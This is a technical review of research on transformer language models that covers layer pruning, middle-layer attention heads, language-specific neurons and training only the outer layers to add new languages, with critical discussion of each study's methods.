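Some deep components do seem to contribute little. Each head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend to something, often the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such heads occur mostly in deeper layers and that removing them barely changes accuracy.

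For moderate pruning, a crude score such as cosine similarity is often good enough for choosing which layers to remove. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proposes a method that takes more computation. When the researchers removed 25% of Llama-3-8B's layers and retrained the model to recover performance, the cosine score worked about as well as the new method, but it did worse at 50%.

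### Choosing an answer and writing one

In Men and colleagues' results, the pruned Llama-2-7B kept its MMLU score but could hardly summarise news articles. Its score on the XSum benchmark fell from 19.4 to 0.67. The score of Baichuan2-7B, a similar model trained mainly on Chinese, fell from 20.8 to 0.04. Llama-2-13B lost much less, falling from 23.5 to 17.6.

Men and colleagues report that the pruned Llama-2-7B kept 86% of its performance on average over 13 benchmarks, but this average hides the collapse in summarisation. It also includes tasks that the intact model couldn't do. On CMNLI, where the model chooses among three possible relations between two Chinese sentences, the intact model scored 33%, the same as guessing, so it had no ability on this task for pruning to reduce. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the intact model's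 score as 1.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested directly whether the effect of removing a layer depends on the form of the answer. They removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored both models on MMLU in different ways. In likelihood scoring, the model's choice is the possible answer to which it assigns the highest probability. In generation scoring, the model writes out its answer token by token.

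Song and colleagues found that, under likelihood scoring, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. Removing middle or deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially when they scored generated answers to the same questions. The earlier belief that deep layers can be removed with little harm therefore seems to result largely from the scoring method.

The scoring method plausibly explains the difference. Under likelihood scoring, the right option only has to stay ahead of three others, so a model with a disturbed distribution can still choose it. A written answer requires many good tokens in a row, and each mistake becomes part of the text the model reads next. If a disturbed model had a 99% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would write 200 tokens without a mistake only 13% of the time. The true effect is smaller because many mistakes don't spoil a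 real answer. Generation scoring can also mark an answer wrong because of an unexpected format, which is weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

On GSM8K, where the models wrote out their calculations, some single layers were very important. In Qwen3-8B, these included layers 6, 23 and 35, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points. The numbering starts at 0, so layer 35 is the model's last layer. Some of this damage may therefore have more to do with producing tokens than with reasoning, though that explanation fits layer 23 less well.

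Other tasks depended almost entirely on early layers. When Llama-3.1-8B had to find the value that belonged to a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing a later one made almost no difference. But Song and colleagues used likelihood scoring here too, so the result doesn't show whether the model could still write out the value.

Gromov and colleagues also reported that removing any layers harmed performance on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Song and colleagues, however, saw almost no harm on HellaSwag when they removed a single middle or late layer from Llama-3.1-8B. The two experiments used different models and removed different numbers of layers.

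### Late layers mostly serve the current token

Damage to the model's output doesn't show whether later layers build on a layer's work. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama-3.1-70B. They skipped one layer and recorded how much the update of each later layer changed. If u is a later layer's normal update and u′ its update after the skip, the score is:

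length of (u − u′) / length of u

A score of 0 means the later layer's update does not change, and a score of 1 means it changes by as much as its own length.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half affected the layers above it much less, but changed the model's prediction about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second-half layers do important work, mostly independently of one another.

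They then skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the stack had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. This agrees with the results of He and colleagues, who skipped late layers for most of the prompt with little loss in performance. It may also help explain why written answers degrade more, since the late layers help choose every token, which happens 200 times in a 200-token answer.

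Near the middle of Llama-3.1-70B, the updates became smaller relative to the hidden state. Before that point, they tended to cancel part of what was already in the residual stream, and afterwards they tended to reinforce it. Logit-lens readings also came closer to the final prediction from there on. Csordás and colleagues therefore describe the second half as refining the probabilities for the current token, much like the last two stages Lad and colleagues proposed.

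They also tested whether harder problems use more layers. For each problem, they computed the average depth of the layers that affected later tokens, weighting each layer by the size of its effect. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question combined. They conclude that the models don't solve a problem by passing partial results from earlier layers to later ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 20 examples per difficulty level, and a few additional deep steps would hardly change an average over 80 layers. The models can also write down partial results and read them back, so they have less need for extra depth.

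Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B from those of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. This gives some reason to expect that a finding at layer 12 of a 24-layer model will apply at layer 24 of a 48-layer model, at least within one model family.

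### Middle-layer heads that matter for reasoning

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the greatest harm from removing components that lie mainly in the middle of the model. This is surprising if most middle layers can be removed with little harm. The difference is that they selected the components before removing them.

Researchers recorded the strength of each attention head's output at each generated token while a model solved 10 GSM8K questions. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much of the pattern over time was visible only in the two heads together and how much was visible in each head alone. They call heads with more of the first composition-oriented and heads with more of the second preservation-oriented. In Qwen3-8B, the composition-oriented heads were mostly in the middle layers, and the preservation-oriented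 heads were more common near the first and last layers.

Zhang and colleagues then removed heads one after another from Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy fell most when they started with the most composition-oriented heads, less when they chose heads at random, and least when they started with the most preservation-oriented ones. They report the same trend in Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models.

They also tested whether the middle layers represent abstract rules. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share no words but follow the same pattern, ABBA. A probe trained on one set of words recognised the patterns in the other set best when it used updates from the middle layers, where the word itself was harder to identify. This experiment tested symbolic rules, whereas the experiment that removed heads tested mathematics.

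These results are compatible with robust middle layers. Deleting one layer removes a few important heads along with many unimportant ones, but similar heads remain in neighbouring layers. Deleting the highest-ranked heads throughout the model removes those similar heads too. The tests also differ. Lad and colleagues mostly tested next-token prediction on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict, whereas one wrong digit can make a GSM8K solution fail.

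The comparison doesn't prove that depth itself is what matters, because Zhang and colleagues ranked heads by score, not by layer. A stricter test would compare composition-oriented heads with an equal number of other heads from the same layers. The comparison also doesn't show that the outer layers are unimportant, because the experiment left the feed-forward parts in place. In the last layer of Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward part accounted for most of the damage.

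In a supporting measurement, Zhang and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers, but Cheng and colleagues had earlier found a peak there. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues used states from the model's own solutions to mathematics problems, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token of short passages. Until someone compares the two kinds of states under the same conditions, intrinsic dimension is weak evidence for what the middle layers do.

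### Running a layer more than once

The middle layers of Llama-2-7B seem to do different jobs, even though the model tolerates the loss of a few of them. Sun and colleagues replaced a growing number of these layers with copies of layer 16, which should have worked if they all did the same job. Performance quickly fell to the level of guessing, and this was by far the most harmful of the changes they tried.

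A comparison of hidden states suggests why repeating a layer did more harm than skipping layers. When five middle layers were skipped, the similarities between the remaining layers followed the same pattern as in the intact model. When the centre layer was repeated instead, the hidden states drifted apart, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Applying the same kind of update repeatedly apparently pushed the states outside the range that the upper layers can handle.

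Repeating a group of different layers can help. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel, averaged the results and fed them back into the same layers. Three rounds worked better than one, but no better than the intact model. The researchers suggest that some layers contribute only after receiving the output of others, which a single parallel round doesn't allow.

Lad and colleagues kept all the layers and ran five neighbouring ones twice each, in an order such as 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating layers in the second half of the model narrowed the output distributions, and repeating those at 80–90% of its depth also improved some benchmark scores. Sun and colleagues saw no such improvement when they ran layers of the intact Llama-2-7B two or three times. A narrower distribution isn't necessarily more accurate, but the narrowing fits the idea that late layers strengthen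 a prediction the model has already begun to form.

### From damage to function

A layer can be active even if removing it does little damage. One reason is redundancy. Suppose two layers each add 3 points to "Seattle", which would be 2 points behind "Portland" without them. "Seattle" leads by 4 with both layers and by 1 with either one alone. Removing either layer alone doesn't change the answer, so both look useless, but removing both changes it to "Portland". The sudden collapse that Gromov and colleagues saw on MMLU is consistent with redundancy, because removing idle layers would not cause a collapse.

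Another reason is self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance in an earlier one. Suppose one layer adds 3 points to the score for "Seattle", and a later layer adds nothing if "Seattle" is already ahead but adds 3 points if it is behind. Removing the first of these layers then leaves the answer unchanged, even though that layer supplies all 3 points in the intact model.

Lad and colleagues suspect that redundancy or self-repair makes the middle layers robust. Their swaps give some evidence that layers adapt to their input. When they moved a layer from around the second stage one place earlier, its feed-forward part produced an update closer to that of the layer it displaced than to its own usual one. In the third stage, the feed-forward parts mostly still produced their usual updates, which suggests that they have more specialised roles.

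Severe damage from removing a layer is also hard to interpret, because the layers above the gap receive inputs of a kind they didn't receive in training. When the first layer is missing, the second receives raw embeddings. The resulting failure shows that the second layer depends on the first, but not that the first layer understands sentences or solves problems.

Replacing a stretch of layers with copies of layer 16 harms a model far more than skipping the same stretch, even though it removes no more of the original layers. The additional damage must come from what the copies add, which shows how much harm unfamiliar inputs can do. After at most 328 million tokens of fine-tuning, or "healing", Gromov and colleagues' pruned models predicted text nearly as well as the intact ones. That is a tiny fraction of Llama-2's original training text, so healing probably repaired a mismatch between layers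 and their inputs more than it retaught lost knowledge. However, it didn't restore MMLU accuracy in models pruned beyond the point where accuracy collapsed, so the mismatch doesn't explain all of the damage.

Selective damage is more informative. If removing a component harms calculation but not reading comprehension, a general breakdown is a less likely explanation. It also helps to compare the result with the effect of removing random components of the same kind and depth. Activation patching partly avoids the problem of general breakdown because it inserts a state that the model produced itself, although that state may not fit the new prompt.

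A developer can't assume that a layer is safe to retrain just because the model works without it. Skipping a middle layer leaves the residual stream unchanged, whereas a retrained layer adds something new to it. The experiments with layer 16 show that an unsuitable addition can do far more harm than a missing one.

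## Switching off neurons tied to one language

Deleting a whole layer removes thousands of neurons, regardless of their function. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues instead looked for the few neurons a model relies on for one language and set only those to zero. If early layers understand the input and late layers generate the output, zeroing such neurons at different depths should harm different abilities. A developer who wants to improve a model's performance in one language could also train just these neurons.

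### Two ways to find the neurons

Zhao and colleagues count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention as well as in the feed-forward part. They score a neuron by how far the layer's output moves when they set its weights to zero:

Imp(N | c) = length of (layer output without N − layer output with N)

Here N is the neuron and c is a document. The layer receives the same input both times. A feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, so its score at a single token is the activation's absolute value times the vector's length. For example, an activation of −3 and a vector of length 0.5 give a score of 1.5. This shortcut allows all the feed-forward neurons in a layer to be scored in parallel. For the queries and keys in attention, Zhao and colleagues approximate the score from the change in attention weights.

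One method assigns a neuron to French if its score reaches a threshold on every one of 50,000 French texts. This rule selects neurons that matter consistently for French, but it doesn't exclude those that matter just as much for English. The sets for different languages do overlap, especially within a language family.

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, selected neurons by how often they were active in each language, without testing whether that activity affected the output. They ran models on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages and recorded how often each feed-forward neuron had a positive activation. For each neuron, they scaled the frequencies to add up to 1 and computed their entropy, which is lower when activity is concentrated in fewer languages. A neuron that is active on 80% of Chinese tokens, 10% of English ones and 10% of French ones has an entropy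 of 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for one that is equally active in all three. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those that were rarely active in any language.

In Llama-2-70B, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 such neurons among 2.29 million. The second of the 80 layers had about 7,000 of them, layers 5–47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues interpret this much as the three-stage account does, with language-specific processing in the early and late layers. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this interpretation. In Llama-2-7B, neurons tied to a relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, were mostly in the middle layers.

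Zeroing the neurons for one language mainly raised perplexity in that language. On open-ended questions, GPT-4 graded the 70B model's Chinese answers 4.3 out of 10 before the change, 2.5 with the Chinese neurons off and 4.2 with random neurons off. Related languages were harder to separate. The grade for Spanish answers fell from 3.5 to 2.0 with the Spanish neurons off and to 2.3 with the French neurons off.

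### Zeroing the neurons stage by stage

Zhao and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama-2, and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They first zeroed a language's neurons in all layers, about 0.13% of the total. Vicuna's average summarisation score in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral's fell from 25.8 to 0.21. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference, so the models depend on these particular neurons to write in those languages. But this test didn't include English, so it doesn't show that the neurons serve only one language.

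They then divided the 32 layers into three stages. In Vicuna, the first 8 layers were for understanding, the last 2 for generation and the 22 in between for solving the task. In Mistral, the first 6 were for understanding and the last 3 for generation. The table gives scores on XQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage. The other languages are German, Chinese and Spanish.

| Layers with zeroed neurons | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
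|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Understanding | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Task-solving | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Generation | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |

Zeroing neurons in Vicuna's understanding layers lowered scores by 7.9 points in languages other than English. Zhao and colleagues report a loss of 0.5 points in English, although the scores they list differ by 1.0. Either way, the loss was much greater outside English, as expected under their hypothesis.

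The result for Vicuna's task-solving layers is harder to interpret. Scores fell by about 15 points on average in both English and the other languages. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model solves tasks in English, whatever the language of the question. But they had selected these neurons for German, Chinese or Spanish, and zeroing the Spanish ones cut the English score from 57.5 to 29.5. A simpler explanation is that the selection included neurons the model uses for every language. In Mistral, the damage was more selective, but zeroing neurons in the task-solving layers harmed the other languages slightly more than zeroing them in the understanding layers, so the understanding test doesn't single out the early layers in that model.

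Zhao and colleagues also propose that the middle layers use attention for reasoning and their feed-forward parts to retrieve knowledge in several languages. On common-sense questions, zeroing the feed-forward neurons in these layers lowered scores outside English by 2.0 points in Vicuna and 2.4 in Mistral, and barely changed them in English. Such small losses are weak support for so specific a division of labour. Zeroing the attention neurons lowered Vicuna's scores by 24.1 points in English and 9.2 in the other languages, so "language-specific" is a poor description of them.

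The evidence is weakest for the generation stage. Zeroing neurons in the generation layers alone lowered the summarisation score in languages other than English by 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral, whereas zeroing them in all layers lowered it by about 26. If the last layers alone put the answer into the right language, the first loss should have been far larger. Most of the larger drop must come from lower layers, or from losing neurons at several depths together. Zhao and colleagues didn't test summarisation with only the understanding neurons off, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

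### Stage boundaries tuned on the same benchmark

To set the boundaries, Zhao and colleagues tried 4, 6 and 8 understanding layers and 2, 3 and 4 generation layers, looking for the choice that harmed Chinese XQuAD most and English least. They also used XQuAD to confirm the understanding stage, and Chinese is one of the three languages in the non-English average, so the choice of boundaries favoured the result they were testing for.

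In Vicuna, the result depends heavily on where the understanding stage is taken to end. Zeroing the Chinese neurons in the first 8 layers lowered the Chinese score by 10.6 points, but zeroing them in the first 6 lowered it by only 0.4. With the boundary two layers lower, the test would have shown almost no understanding stage in Chinese. The effect was more gradual in Mistral, with losses of 2.5, 9.4 and 11.7 points for the first 4, 6 and 8 layers.

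Tuning doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because zeroing understanding neurons still causes an average loss of 6.4 points in both models when Chinese is excluded. Their early layers seem to contain neurons that matter more for German and Spanish than for English, but a developer can't use this experiment to find where the understanding stage ends.

### Newer models and other ways of choosing

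Newer models have most of their language-specific neurons near the output. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied Tang and colleagues' method to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) and two Aya Expanse models, using 21 languages. In Llama, the neurons were concentrated in layers 17–28 of 32, with few in the first half. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found Spanish and Chinese neurons mainly in the final layers of three chat models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions merged the early, language-specific processing into the shared representation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama-3.1 model in *Language Arithmetics* had no such training.

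Early layers could play a part in understanding even if they lack language-specific neurons. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that help move hidden states between the representations of different languages. A search for language-specific neurons would miss many of these because they are not specific to one language.

Armstrong and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that some neurons are selective. They chose 2% of neurons for each of four domains (English, Spanish, Chinese and program code) and compared zeroing them with zeroing random neurons. Depending on the model, zeroing a domain's own neurons made perplexity on that domain 6 to 29 times as high as zeroing random neurons did. Perplexity on the other domains hardly changed on average. However, these four domains are relatively easy to separate because no two are as similar as French and Spanish.

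Low perplexity in other languages doesn't guarantee that other abilities are unaffected. When Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the Chinese neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, its accuracy on English mathematics problems was 10 points lower than when they zeroed random neurons. In the other two models, the difference was less than 2 points. Zeroing the code neurons lowered mathematics accuracy by 16 to 24 points in all three models. The researchers found no comparable neurons for academic subjects. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in a single subject area, although a probe identified the subject with over 85% accuracy. Selecting neurons may therefore work for languages but not for topics such as biology or law.

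Some later tests found little effect. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, zeroed the neurons that Tang and colleagues' method selects in Llama-2-7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests. With the English neurons off, its score on MMLU stayed at 45.8%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 42.5%. Le and Li then chose neurons by tracing the model's output backwards to estimate how much each neuron contributed. Zeroing their Vietnamese neurons cut the Vietnamese score from 37.2% to 22.3%, about the level of guessing, but it also cut the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%. Their method found neurons with a larger effect, but the effect was not limited to Vietnamese.

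The form of the test probably accounts for part of the disagreement. As with removing whole layers, a model can still choose the right option when its writing has deteriorated. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, report that zeroing language neurons in Llama-3.1 and Mistral Nemo raised perplexity without a matching loss on tasks. This holds for XNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate and Llama lost at most 1.5 points. But on XQuAD, which requires the exact answer, zeroing the neurons selected with Tang and colleagues' method lowered Llama's score from 38 to 23 in Hindi and from 56 to 33 in Chinese.

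Counting only positive activations can also miss important neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of a neuron's activations across languages, including negative values. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the English neurons found by Tang and colleagues' method had no measurable effect, while switching off those found by the new method clearly worsened English predictions. Over 93% of the neurons the new method linked to Chinese were also linked to at least one other language, most often Japanese, so whether a neuron counts as specific to Chinese depends partly on whether the comparison includes Japanese.

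Neurons that languages share may be becoming more important. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, applied a zeroing test to 20 models and six languages. Within series such as Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, later models had a higher ratio of neurons that mattered in all six languages to neurons that mattered in only some. They call the second group exclusive, although it includes neurons that matter for several languages, such as French and German but not Thai.

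### Training only the selected neurons

Zhao and colleagues also trained the neurons they had found, using the base version of Mistral-7B and Wikipedia articles in one language at a time. With 400 documents per language, the average score in German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian rose by 3.4 points in mathematics, 4.4 on XQuAD, 4.3 on common-sense questions and 2.3 in summarisation. In four languages with less training data, average scores rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not improve scores.

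English also improved, from 41.1 to 44.6, when the training text was in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili, a larger gain than in any of those four languages. Zhao and colleagues see this as a benefit of keeping the languages' neurons separate. But English should have stayed the same if the neurons served only the language in training, so training probably changed something that the languages share.

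Scores were lower with 800 documents than with 400. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to Wikipedia and suggest mixing in other sources. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which suggests that the drop in scores with more data may not be general. They selected neurons with Tang and colleagues' method and trained them on up to 100 million tokens in each of 12 languages, such as Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. In further runs with 50 to 200 million tokens, more data helped in five of seven languages, but not in Maltese or Lithuanian.

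Their results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the 12 languages, were:

| What they trained | Share of weights | Target-language tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| Language neurons | 0.2–1% | 33.0 | 63.0 |
| Random neurons | 0.2–1% | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| LoRA on feed-forward parts | 0.7% | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| Whole model | 100% | 11.9 | 25.5 |

Training the whole model made it worse even in the target languages, so that run probably went badly wrong and is a poor baseline. Training random neurons is a better baseline because it changes the same number of weights. However, the random neurons were spread evenly over the layers, while most of the language neurons were in the upper layers. Part of the language neurons' advantage could therefore come from training better layers. Comparing them with random neurons from the same layers would show whether it does.

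The gains also varied by model and language. Aya Expanse improved by 21.5 points in Maltese, but Mistral Nemo lost 2.4 in Slovenian. The general tests covered knowledge and common sense in English, so they don't show whether the models kept their ability in other languages or their safety training.

Mondal and colleagues found that training language neurons in Llama-3.1 on a task in English did not improve its performance on the same task in Vietnamese, Hindi or Urdu. Their method also trained the attention layers, which may have been enough to learn the task. Gurgurov and colleagues instead trained on text in the target language, which gives the selected neurons something new to learn about that language.

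## Training only the first or last layers on a new language

When Gurgurov and colleagues trained language neurons, part of the gain may have come from the layers those neurons were in. In *Positional Cognitive Specialization*, Salim, Ku and Pao (2026) varied only which layers they trained. They taught Llama-2-7B a new language by training its first layers, its last layers, or some at each end, and tested how well it understood and wrote the language. This is the most direct test so far of whether the two abilities depend on different layers, at least while a model is acquiring them.

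### Teaching Llama-2 from either end

The new languages were Javanese and Sundanese, both from the Indonesian island of Java. Salim and colleagues trained the model for one pass over 52,000 instructions with answers, which Google Translate had translated into each language.

In each run, they trained k of the 32 layers and kept the others fixed. They trained the first k layers and the embedding in the front runs, and the last k layers and the unembedding in the rear runs, increasing k from 2 to 32 in steps of two. In a third series, they split k equally between the two ends and trained both the embedding and the unembedding.

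Translation can test understanding and writing separately. To translate a Javanese word into French, the model has to understand Javanese but write only French, which it already knows. Translating from French into Javanese requires it to write Javanese instead. The tests also paired Javanese with German, Russian and Chinese, and each prompt included four solved examples.

| Layers trained | Into Javanese | Out of Javanese |
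|---|---|---|
| First ten | no gain | close to training the whole model |
| Last ten | high accuracy | almost no gain |

A model with only its rear layers trained might thus translate "fleur" as "kembang", the Javanese for "flower", but fail to translate "kembang" back. Rear runs barely improved translation out of Javanese until k was large enough for the trained region to extend into the front of the model. The pattern was the same for Sundanese. The difference between front and rear runs appeared within the first few hundred of about 3,250 training steps and kept growing.

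Training only the last layers also did worse on sentiment classification and primary-school exam questions, which require the model to read the new language but write very little of it.

### Why two opposite failures are stronger evidence than one

In Salim and colleagues' tests, the front runs failed at translating into Javanese but did better than the back runs at translating out of it. The second result counts against the explanation that the front layers learn less from the same data, and too little to write Javanese. If that were the reason, the front runs should have done worse in both directions.

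Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. In the standard example, described in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speaking, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. Salim and colleagues draw the same comparison.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof of what a double dissociation rules out. Applied to Llama-2, it starts by assuming that one quantity p, the amount of Javanese learned, determines both scores:

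into Javanese = f(p), out of Javanese = g(p)

Neither f nor g decreases as p rises, but they can otherwise differ, so one task may be much harder than the other. The rear runs scored higher on translation into Javanese, so if p determined both scores, they would have the larger p and would score at least as high on translation out of Javanese. They scored lower, so no single quantity of this kind explains both results.

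The evidence doesn't establish that the model has two separate modules. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a neural network with a single mechanism that produced apparent double dissociations as extreme cases of ordinary variation in performance. The pattern in Llama-2 is unlikely to be due to chance, because it recurred in two languages, with several partner languages and at many values of k. But all the training runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much a single result would vary between seeds.

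The scores themselves are also open to objection. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to separate comprehension from production in small models (GPT-2, OPT and Pythia) and concluded that scores based on a model's output can't do it. For example, if a model ranks the right word first among all words, it must also rank that word above any single alternative in a comprehension test. These scores therefore can't show that a model can write a word but not recognise it. Salim and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the answers to their two tests are in different languages, one of which is already familiar to the model.

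Unlike brain damage, which removes an ability, these runs add one. They show which layers can learn to write Javanese while the others stay fixed, though the fixed layers may still contribute. Training a given number of layers at each end often worked better than training that number at only one end. The two-ended model has twice as many trained layers, which could explain the gain, but there is also reason to expect training both ends to help, because a model that writes Javanese has to read the Javanese examples in its prompt and the word-pieces it has already written.

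### Moving the trained layers towards the middle

To test whether the position of the layers matters, Salim and colleagues trained eight layers in four positions. They began with the outermost layers, 0–3 and 28–31, and moved each group four layers inwards at a time until the groups met at layers 12–19. After training only the outermost layers, the model translated words almost as well as after full training. Word translation got worse with each move inwards, and with the central layers it was about as good as with no training. The other tasks showed the same trend to varying degrees.

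Their practical rule, CogSym, is to train only the outermost quarter of the layers, split evenly between the first and last layers. On the downstream tasks, this came within 2–3% of training the whole model. Choosing layers by their number of language-specific neurons worked poorly because it favoured the later layers. Ranking layers by Fisher information did about as well as CogSym but required more data and computing.

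Salim and colleagues estimate that the rule could save up to 75% of the computing, but the saving in arithmetic is probably much smaller. A training step has three parts that take roughly equal amounts of computation: running the text through the model, passing the error signal back through the layers, and calculating how each weight should change. Keeping the middle layers fixed saves only the last part for those layers, because the error signal still has to pass through them to reach the first layers. This reduces the total by about a quarter. The saving in memory is larger, because the training program stores several extra numbers for every weight it changes.

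The pattern was nearly identical with LoRA. Training the front layers again helped with understanding, and training the rear layers helped with writing, so the result does not depend on changing all the weights in a layer.

### Training one end after the other

A developer whose hardware has little memory could train the front and rear layers in separate runs, which halves the memory needed. Salim and colleagues tried both orders. Translation into Javanese was almost 10% worse when they trained the rear layers first than when they trained both sets together, but only minimally worse when they trained the front layers first. For translation out of Javanese, training the rear layers first worked best. In both directions, the model did better when the layers most important for the task were trained last.

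A likely cause is that the front layers changed, so the rear layers received hidden states they had not been trained on. Salim and colleagues suggest that catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys earlier learning, may play a part. That is less likely, because the second run kept the rear layers fixed and so can't have overwritten them.

### The embedding, the unembedding and the training text

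The front runs also trained the embedding, and the rear runs also trained the unembedding, so these matrices could account for part of the double dissociation. In Llama-2-7B, each has 131 million parameters, about two-thirds as many as a layer. Training the embedding might help the model recognise Javanese word-pieces, and training the unembedding might make it more likely to write them.

The matrices can't explain the whole effect. Salim and colleagues trained the unembedding in every rear run, yet accuracy rose as they added layers. If they also trained both matrices in all four runs of the position test, as they did in the two-ended series, the failure with layers 12–19 shows that training the matrices alone teaches the model very little.

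Results from a newer model suggest that the matrices may matter more than this. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, taught Llama-3.1-8B Swahili using 1.2 billion tokens of web text. When they trained only the first layer, the last layer and the two matrices, accuracy on the Swahili version of XCOPA, a two-choice test of common sense, rose from 55.0% to 66.0%. Training the whole model raised it to 66.8%. The matrices contained about 70% of the parameters trained in the smaller run, so training them could account for much of the gain. A run that trained only the matrices would test this.

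Another weakness is that Google Translate produced both the training text and the Javanese and Sundanese words in the word-translation test, so a model could score well by learning how Google Translate tends to translate words. The exam questions and the sentence-translation test don't depend on Google Translate's output, and they showed a similar division between the first and last layers. Still, translated text tends to be simpler and closer to English than what native speakers write, which may make it easier to learn without changing the middle layers.

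Javanese and Sundanese also belong to the same language family, and both normally use the Latin alphabet, so the experiment is weak evidence of what happens with an unrelated language or a new script. Owodunni and Kumar's method worked worst for Urdu in Llama-3.1. They attribute this to the tokeniser, which splits Urdu's script into too many pieces and stays the same when only a few layers are trained.

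### Outer layers in newer models

Owodunni and Kumar's main method, LayRA, applies LoRA to the first ten and last two layers and also trains the two matrices. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with Galician, Swahili and Urdu. In Llama, LayRA achieved most of the gain from applying LoRA to every layer. Swahili accuracy on XCOPA was 64.6% with LayRA and 66.2% with LoRA on every layer. On XNLI, it was 45.3% and 47.7%, up from 39.2% before training. In Galician, both methods scored 54.0% on XNLI. LayRA also preserved the models' other languages somewhat better on average.

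They arrived at the uneven split by varying the number of layers at each end from one to ten. The tests they used explain some of the apparent contradiction with CogSym's equal split. In every test, the model chose among given answers, so it had to understand Swahili but not write it. Given Salim and colleagues' results, such tests should favour the front layers. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) likewise recommends training early layers when adapting Qwen3 models to a specialist subject, which need not involve writing in a new language.

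In *Enemray*, Ahmed (2026) used the same idea to teach Gemma 4 E4B Hassaniya, an Arabic variety spoken mainly in Mauritania. The first training stage applied LoRA to layers 0–9 and 40–41 of the model's 42 layers, kept both matrices fixed, and used 20.9 million tokens of mostly natural text. This avoided two weaknesses of the Llama-2 experiment. The finished model translated from English into Hassaniya better than any other model in the comparison. But a later stage trained all the layers on 46,532 conversations, and Ahmed did not try other sets of layers in the first stage. The result therefore shows that the method can be part of successful training, but it does not show that the outer layers learned the language by themselves.

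The best evidence from a newer model on training only the last layers is Tamo and colleagues' work on Qwen-3-32B. When the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, the model answered MMLU questions in the language of the question only 8% of the time. Training the last two layers raised this to 99.6%, with an accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 78.8% after training the whole model. Qwen could already write in these languages, so it only had to learn when to use them, which is a smaller change than learning to write Javanese.

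Tamo and colleagues also trained randomly chosen layers, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 66.6% to 0.1%. They take this as proof that the choice of layers matters, but a drop to almost zero suggests that the training run itself went wrong, for example because the weight changes were too large for those layers. This result is therefore a poor baseline for judging the last two layers.

### The middle layers and mathematics

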